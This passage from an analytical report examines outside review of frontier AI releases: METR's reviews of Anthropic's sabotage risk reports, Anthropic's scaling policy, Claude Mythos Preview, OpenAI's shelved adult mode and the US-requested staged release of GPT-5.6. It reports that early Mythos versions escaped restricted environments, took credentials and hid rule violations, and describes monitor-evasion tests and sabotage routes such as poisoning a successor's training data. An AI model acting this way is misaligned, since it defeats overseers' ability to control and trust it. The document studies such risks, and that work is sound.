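Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested many snapshots of Opus 4 and wrote a capability report. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report. It included scores from every snapshot, in case an early one was stronger in some area than the final model. Anthropic therefore treated early snapshots as evidence of what the model could do, but treated the early snapshot that Apollo tested as out of date. The difference is defensible, because later training can remove a tendency to deceive much more easily than it can remove knowledge of virology.

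Opus 4 did substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 on tasks related to acquiring viruses, and several outside specialists reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tested. The evaluators could neither confirm nor rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. This rule would have triggered the stronger safeguards for the uncertain 67% score in the earlier example.

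The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination, and Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic called the choice for Opus 4 "precautionary" and "provisional", which makes it sound more voluntary than it was. The policy required the stricter standard once the two officials accepted that the evidence was inconclusive. Their contribution was to acknowledge that uncertainty, since executives in a hurry could have argued that the same results ruled the threshold out.

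Anthropic reran the biology questions that had drawn harmful answers, and the new filters blocked all of those answers.

Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing gives the impression that the company loosened the requirement because it would soon have to meet it.

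Anthropic never got a clear answer on whether the biological danger from its models was high, which was the question behind the decision. By February 2026, it was describing a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests but passing them did not prove that the danger was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

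### METR reviews a risk report

Apollo had tested a model, but later in 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review the company's own argument that its models were safe and identify any weaknesses in it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine routes, such as poisoning a successor's training data or leaking Anthropic's secrets, and concluded that the risk was "very low" but not negligible. Anthropic described the exercise as practice, since its policy did not yet require such a report.

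METR saw far more than the public did. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the materials it saw, including the unredacted report, a draft critique by the Alignment Stress Testing team, sample data from the alignment assessment, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached the next autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether any of them had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on, but METR could not publish the answers.

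METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had good evidence for the claim. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting an automated monitor. The model never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task even after testers told it not to.

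But METR argued that a model might act on a simple bad motive without writing out any reasoning, in which case the evaluations could miss it. This was a particular worry with Opus 4, because Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful thoughts in writing. METR considered such hidden motives unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Neither reason would necessarily apply to a much stronger model.

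Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant, while the published version listed 12, three of them significant. At least a dozen of the original problems no longer appeared, since some of the 12 were new. At METR's request, Anthropic also told readers more about the redacted evidence it had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The conclusion stayed the same, and Anthropic wrote that its edits clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards.

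Anthropic chose METR for this work, and METR could see the evidence only with Anthropic's cooperation. Neither the introduction to Anthropic's report nor METR's executive summary mentions a fee.

The review also came late. Both documents appeared on 28 October 2025, five months after Opus 4 launched. By then Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. Anthropic had flagged these newer models' awareness of being tested as a warning sign for its methods.

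METR did two more reviews in 2026 and made the effect of its comments easier to trace than before. In February Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and on 3 March it sent METR a revised version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revision, and METR published it together with its review of the February original. METR found the evidence in the revision generally clear but wanted more analysis in places, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revision.

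In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's first company-wide risk report in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It again published two reviews, one of the report as received and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and advised readers to use the first. Publishing both is useful because readers who see only comments on the corrected text cannot tell what the company would have said without the reviewer.

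### Outside review becomes a rule

Version 3 of the scaling policy, in February 2026, turned the pilot into a procedure. It requires an external review to address nearly the same questions METR had answered in October about whether the information was adequate, the analysis rigorous and the redactions fair.

The new rules give reviewers some real protections. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report with almost no redactions. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic cannot otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review.

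However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires a review only if the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, which in practice means it could dramatically speed up AI research. None of the company's models qualified when the policy came out.

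External review also comes after the main decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report and any deployment plans that follow from it, considering any outside feedback already available. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and within a week to an external reviewer, who has 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants the external review to come before the board's and says it may later require this, but it has not promised to wait for reviewers before a release.

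In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "effectively" grading its own homework. Anthropic argued that no established organisations exist to do outside reviews. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create some by committing to work with them. They still welcomed the risk reports, because no other frontier developer explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed.

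In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to approve reviewers and to request reviews that the rules do not otherwise require, which made this arrangement stricter. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust and the board about its choice of reviewers. Anthropic still proposes the candidates, but the Trust can now reject one it thinks is too friendly to the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also allows a review that the Trust requests to be private, so the Trust could get an independent opinion on a subject that Anthropic would not want to discuss in public.

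The requirement for internal review, by contrast, became slightly weaker. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each risk report. By version 3.4 the company only had to solicit internal feedback, which could all come from people who had written the report.

If the executives justify going ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, they cannot decide alone, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This is the nearest thing in Anthropic's rules to a veto from outside management, and it applies to the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

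### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the abstract, Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the model from general release because of its "large increase in capabilities". A limited group of partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. In May 2025, Opus 4 had solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. Mythos Preview solved every one it was given, according to *Overview*, a summary of the system card. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that, if the model had been released, anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating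 system and browser. He could think of only one earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-2, that its developer had at first kept from the public entirely.

Anthropic's scaling policy did not require any of this. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation and mentioned phased deployment as a possible response, but version 3.0 omitted cyber operations. Six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic made its most restrictive release decision because of concerns about cyber operations.

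The policy arguably failed, since its thresholds did not cover the most dangerous aspect of Anthropic's most dangerous model. The executives also arguably showed caution that nobody had demanded of them, at an obvious commercial cost. Such caution is welcome, but a different chief executive, or the same one facing a stronger competitor, could have released Mythos Preview without breaking the policy.

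In the abstract, Anthropic presents the decision as its own and does not attribute the recommendation to any internal or external evaluator. Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on deployment plans, so they most likely made the choice. The compulsory outside review would not have helped, because it is triggered by a model's ability to automate research, and a model could be able to break into almost any computer without meeting that condition.

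### Internal use before the announcement

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but had deployed an early version internally on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same summary. Earlier versions of the model had occasionally escaped from restricted environments, taken credentials they were not supposed to use, and covered up their rule violations. The finished model behaved better than its predecessors by most measures, but it was also far more capable, so a rare lapse could do more damage.

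Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on the same day as that internal deployment. As written, the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval covers internal deployments too, but the policy did not require an outsider to examine the model first. If Anthropic determined that an internal model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of them. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, which may be some time after staff begin to use the model. If the April card was the first such discussion, Anthropic met the deadline provided that it made the determination on or after 8 March, 12 days into internal use.

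Later risk reports must also explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The policy therefore relies on after-the-fact explanations for internal use. Apollo went further in 2025, when it advised against letting even Anthropic's own staff use the early version of Opus 4.

METR's published reviews lagged behind these events. Its March review of Opus 4.6 came out more than two weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Its May review, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, came out a month after the public learned of Mythos Preview, a much stronger model.

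### What changed before the next Mythos models

Anthropic promised in the Mythos Preview card that its findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. It later resumed general release of models at the top of its range. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz discusses the system card for both models and calls Fable 5 the best model then available to the public.

The written rules changed in smaller ways. The Trust gained its powers over reviewers three weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement, although Anthropic did not present the two as connected. In May the company refined its rules on when it must publish a separate analysis of one model between risk reports. By version 3.4, in July, the rules required this analysis if a new public model was significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic had already analysed publicly.

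None of these revisions created a cyber threshold. Version 3.4 still lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Regardless of the safeguards Anthropic applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its policy did not require a successor to Mythos Preview to pass a cyber test before public release.

### How much the reviewers changed

Critics of this kind of review say that the developer picks its reviewers, supplies their evidence and can ignore their conclusions. Anthropic's record supports much of this. Anthropic chose Apollo and METR itself. METR could ask for more material and often got it, but it could not check whether Anthropic had left out something METR did not know to ask for. No version of the policy requires the executives to follow a reviewer's advice or to answer it point by point.

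METR's comments made Anthropic's arguments more precise and its redactions easier to understand. Apollo's warning may have contributed to the training changes in Opus 4, but it is unclear how much, because Anthropic says it had already noticed the same problems. There is no public sign that any of these reviews changed whether or when Anthropic released a model.

That is less damning than it may sound, because METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion, as a competent reviewer should if a careful company has written a sound report. The arrangement has not yet faced the harder case in which METR or another reviewer decides that the risk is high and the executives want to launch anyway.

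Apollo's advice is the closest Anthropic has come to that, and it suggests a modest improvement. When an evaluator advises against deploying a version of a model, Anthropic could commit to letting the evaluator repeat the same tests on the version it plans to release, and to publishing the new result beside its own explanation. Anthropic's executives would still decide, but in May 2025 they would have known before deciding whether Apollo agreed that the problem was fixed or still objected.

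## ChatGPT's planned adult mode: a warning from outside advisers

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would let adults have sexually explicit conversations, a feature that became known as adult mode. Three months later, OpenAI's own council of outside experts on well-being unanimously objected. Adult mode would change an existing product, not introduce a new frontier model, and the emotional harms that worried the council fall outside the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group had no obvious part in the decision. The episode is included here because outside advisers rarely give a developer such a plain answer about a launch. Unlike Apollo and METR, these advisers had no test results or review of their own to publish, so their influence depended on whether OpenAI's executives listened.

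### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI consulted many of the experts informally during 2025. That September, it wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the council would help it define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards. The council first met in person in early October, and OpenAI introduced its members on 14 October.

Most of them study how technology affects mental health, especially in young people. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), as the page stood in June 2026, lists six:

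- David Bickham, who researches young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital
- Mathilde Cerioli, a cognitive neuroscientist at everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies the use of technology to treat depression and anxiety
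- Robert Ross, a former pediatrician who ran a large health foundation

Press accounts of the January meeting give the number as eight. The difference alone is no evidence that anyone resigned over adult mode.

The members' job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the company still decides which risks to accept. The members also leave testing to others, including some doctors in the Global Physician Network, a separate pool of more than 250, who test how ChatGPT responds to people in difficulty.

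The council's advisers had already influenced some features. Before OpenAI launched parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of the messages. OpenAI had already decided to build those controls, and the advisers were helping to improve them, but they questioned whether it should launch adult mode at all.

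### From Altman's post to the January meeting

Altman announced the feature on X a few hours after OpenAI introduced the council. He planned to launch it in December and presented it as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the remark was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. It is unclear whether anyone had mentioned the idea to the council at its first session the week before.

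Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). He had a point, since refusing to write erotica for any adult restricts many people it wouldn't harm. But OpenAI also stood to gain from the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue, and the announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

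In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Journal's report, says that the company had already told the members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. The members objected that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age limit. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports a vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning, so there may not have been a formal ballot.

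OpenAI chose the council's members, which makes their unanimous warning harder to dismiss than criticism from a campaign group. But it chose them for their knowledge of mental health and child development, and nobody on the council was assigned to represent adults who wanted the feature. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of a serious risk, and weaker evidence about whether the benefits could justify it.

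### How many minors would get through

Some minors get around almost any age limit, so the second objection depends on how many would get around this one. To keep them out, OpenAI relied mainly on a system that predicts whether a user is under 18, which it began introducing worldwide in January. It had told Fortune (2025) that anyone whose age it could not confidently confirm would get the under-18 version, and that adults would have ways to prove their age.

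At one point the system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to the Journal. Business Today (2026) reported that the Financial Times later put the error rate at over 10%, and that OpenAI said in reply that the system's performance was in line with industry standards and that the company was still improving it.

About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean treating 12 million of them as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users in all, and if the system recognised all 800 million adults correctly, minors would make up 1.5% of the 812 million people it treated as adults. A product manager could therefore truthfully report that more than 98% of the people with access would be adults, even though a child psychologist could also truthfully report that the system would let in about one minor in eight.

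Neither figure is an estimate of how many teenagers would have used the feature, because many would not have looked for it. A reliable identity check would also have stopped most of the minors whom the prediction system missed, but reports differ on whether OpenAI planned one. Business Today reported that users would probably have to verify that they were over 18, while The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described an approach based on age prediction "rather than hard identity checks".

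OpenAI could also have let in fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as under 18, but this would have turned away more adults. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* noted that some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT took them for teenagers. Choosing between those errors is partly a question of values, and experts on child development could have given useful advice on it if they had the figures. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI showed the council the 12% estimate.

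### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI vice president in charge of product policy, also opposed adult mode and had told colleagues so. The product policy team writes the rules and safeguards for the use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

According to TechSpot, a male colleague had accused Beiermeister of sex discrimination. OpenAI gave this as the reason for the dismissal and said that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" at the company. Futurism reported that she told the Journal the allegation was "absolutely false". She had opposed the plan before OpenAI dismissed her, but the public evidence does not establish that her opposition had anything to do with the dismissal.

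### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, and postponed it again in early March. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. The Decoder reports that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay.

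Even so, the Journal reported in mid-March that OpenAI hoped to launch adult mode in about a month. The first version would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" with no timeline, and said OpenAI would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment. According to the newspaper, engineers had found it hard to make models produce explicit material after training them to avoid it, and when they used sexual training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality. The newspaper also reported that some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and that some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", at a time when xAI's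 Grok was in trouble for generating fake nude images of real people, including children.

In August 2026, OpenAI began using its age-prediction system for a different purpose, moving every user it identified as under 18 to a stricter version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A mistake matters less there, because a teenager the system misses gets the ordinary chatbot rather than an erotic one. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the limits on erotic content remained. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date since.

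### Whether the warning made a difference

The claim that OpenAI ignored its council fits the first two months after the meeting well. OpenAI had told the members it would go ahead. It postponed the feature in early March, but its spokesperson cited other priorities, and in mid-March it was still preparing to launch. The earlier delay, from December, can't have been a response to the January warning, though individual members may have raised concerns before then.

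OpenAI also had many other reasons to stop. In the same week, it closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz, a technology law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called the retreat "a pure business decision" by a company that did not want to alarm investors. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Neither expert mentioned the council in the remarks Axios published.

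The Next Web, by contrast, counts the advisers among those whose objections led OpenAI to shelve the feature. The best evidence for this is the promised research on emotional attachment, the council's first concern. But OpenAI's own staff had also warned of compulsive use and of users neglecting real relationships, so the idea for the research may have come from staff.

The warning was not enough to stop the project, since work continued for about two months. We don't know whether OpenAI would have launched adult mode if the council had approved. The warning may have had more effect once the Journal published it, because the phrase "sexy suicide coach" gave nervous investors another reason to object. This is a guess based on timing, as the company confirmed the hold within two weeks. The minutes of the January meeting and the document executives used to make their March decision would be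 much better evidence, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either.

Earlier, after a study with MIT on heavy users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed, and that the idea lapsed until months later, when reports emerged of how badly ChatGPT had affected some users. As with adult mode, OpenAI acted on concerns about well-being only after outside events had made them harder to put off.

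### Advice without formal powers

As OpenAI publicly describes it, the council has no veto. This is reasonable, because a few part-time specialists in one field would not be accountable for the consequences of blocking a product. But OpenAI has also not committed to answering the council's objections, which is harder to defend because executives can hear a unanimous warning and proceed without saying why they disagree.

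The published terms also give the council no right to make its advice public, whereas drug advisory committees in the United States usually publish theirs. OpenAI promised to share what came out of the work, but the public learned of the January warning from a newspaper. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on 27 February, said the company was "working closely" with the council's experts on a feature that alerts a trusted person when a user may need support. It did not mention that the council had opposed adult mode a month earlier. Readers could reasonably have concluded from the post that the advisers were content with OpenAI's direction.

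The members had good reason to stay, since OpenAI later released the trusted-contact feature and credited them with informing it. An adviser who resigns in protest gives up that kind of influence. But staying also lets OpenAI cite the council's help in public while the council's disagreements remain private.

The council also depends on OpenAI for information about unreleased products. Members could predict from their own research that some users would become dependent, but they could not measure how often the planned version encouraged dependence. By October 2025, OpenAI had a test for emotional reliance, which it developed after the flattery episode. If OpenAI had run the test on adult mode and shared the results, the council could have addressed the risks of that specific product as well as giving a general warning.

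OpenAI has since accepted more detailed terms with other outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. Those assessors examine evidence inside the company, so the council would not need all the same rules. But OpenAI could promise to answer any unanimous objection in writing before a launch, and to publish both if it goes ahead. Under such a promise, OpenAI would have had to say how many minors it was prepared to let into adult mode and how it would notice that a user was becoming dependent.

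The same questions apply to the Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside security specialists. OpenAI announced the council on 10 December 2025, the day it said it would plan as though new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Cybersecurity falls under the Preparedness Framework, so these advisers, unlike the well-being council, could influence a release decision if the Safety Advisory Group chose to consult them. Like the well-being council, they would depend on OpenAI for access to the model and its test results before a release.

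## GPT-5.6: the US government asks for a staged release

The well-being council's objection did not persuade OpenAI to drop adult mode. In June 2026, however, OpenAI agreed to the Trump administration's request to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers before releasing it to the public. OpenAI disliked the arrangement and apparently had no legal duty to accept it.

### The request and OpenAI's response

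On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff that OpenAI would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped a general release would follow a couple of weeks later.

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, according to Quartz (2026). They wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) wrote that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

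The public evidence about the danger comes from OpenAI, which had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the largest, Sol, as the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April, and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

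The government has not published any evidence of its own. The similarity to Mythos Preview probably explains the request, but officials may also have known something about likely attackers that OpenAI did not.

OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the phased release, writing that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But it objected to this kind of government process becoming the "long-term default", saying such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

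Accounts of the customer checks differ. Altman told staff that the government was approving customers, while OpenAI's public post said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that, according to the company, OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. If officials could get a name removed, their feedback amounted to approval. It is not publicly known whether they objected to anyone.

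### The authority behind the request

Trump began his second term promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Mythos had helped change the administration's approach. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models".

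A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework. Officials approached OpenAI about three weeks into that period, so OpenAI was following the procedure before it had been established.

The order also bars reading that section as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, but it doesn't change the government's existing powers. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the decision but took the models offline, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, and legally it probably was. But OpenAI had just seen the government act against a competitor,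 so it had good reason to take the request seriously.

### How the restriction ended

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran additional tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company had already planned two more weeks of attack testing by human experts, so the government's request may have delayed the launch only slightly.

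*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) described the outcome as a sign-off by the Commerce Department, ending a preview that had reached about 20 partners. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

The official was probably right about the law, and Stan was probably right about what happened, since OpenAI waited until the government was satisfied. The denial matters because it leaves no official responsible for the result. OpenAI's leadership accepted the risk of the public launch, but it is less clear who was responsible for the preview. If one of the 20 partners had misused the model, OpenAI could have pointed out that officials had checked the list, and officials could have replied that OpenAI was free to ignore their feedback.

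Neither OpenAI nor the US government appears to have published what the extra tests found, or which result would have prolonged the restriction. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the results reassured officials or whether officials had run out of reasons to keep the restriction in place.

### What the testing centre can do

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

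The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, distinguishes these agreements from the arrangements in the executive order. The centre signed its first agreements in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised it access to major new models before and after release. Its tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered the dangers that most concern a government, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

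The executive order does not mention the centre, which has no known power to stop a launch. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the NSA's director decides which models the order covers, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, which the administration added after an earlier draft. Formally, then, the centre only reports what it finds. Its work mattered more in June because OpenAI was waiting for officials to finish testing. When a company waits for test results, a small team that falls behind can hold up a launch without recommending a delay.

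The team is small. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

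### Testers who report to the White House

The Associated Press also said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Earlier, on 12 October, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, citing a White House official. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report.

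Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited them to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around April. If that is right, the people who asked for the restriction may already have had some influence over the testers, who did their work before the restriction ended.

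The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and its statement neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. It said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

A government tester who answers to the official making the decision faces the same kind of pressure as a tester inside a company, but it can work in either direction. An official who has publicly delayed a model may want the tests to justify the delay, while one who has promised the industry light regulation may want them to find no problems. Critics quoted by ABC News worry mainly that officials will alter or play down findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a result on GPT-5.6.

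There are also arguments for a closer connection. Test results are of little use if they never reach the people who decide, and supporters argue that working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A White House official told The Information that there had been coordination problems. But officials could read the centre's reports promptly without managing the people who write them. A rule could, for example, require the centre to finish and sign its findings before anyone at the White House decides what to ask of the developer. With neither such a rule nor a published report, outsiders cannot tell a technical finding from a political judgement.

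### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration finished the review framework by its deadline of 1 August. Three days later it went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

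Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various administration officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge. The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

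Officials encouraged the companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This avoids what happened with Opus 4, when Apollo objected to a version that Anthropic later changed. But it also means the government receives the model when the developer has little time to fix problems and a lot to lose from a delay.

Employees would also have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most release rules don't cover. Volunteering would then hinder research at a company that relies on its newest model for that work.

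The executive order's 30-day limit applies only to the period before a model goes to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so developers could face a preview like the one for GPT-5.6 in addition to the 30 days.

The threshold for coverage is classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Axios quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Keeping some test questions secret makes sense because developers could train models to answer them, but that reason doesn't apply to who reviews a model, how long they have, or what happens if they disagree with the developer. Secrecy may also weaken the scheme. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing would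 not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have released or revised the framework since.

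Instead, the administration has added a separate nonbinding accord on safety. As of November, it had not explained how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December its AI task force agreed deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for internal safety controls and for hiring external safety auditors, the latter by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

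### The UK institute's narrower role

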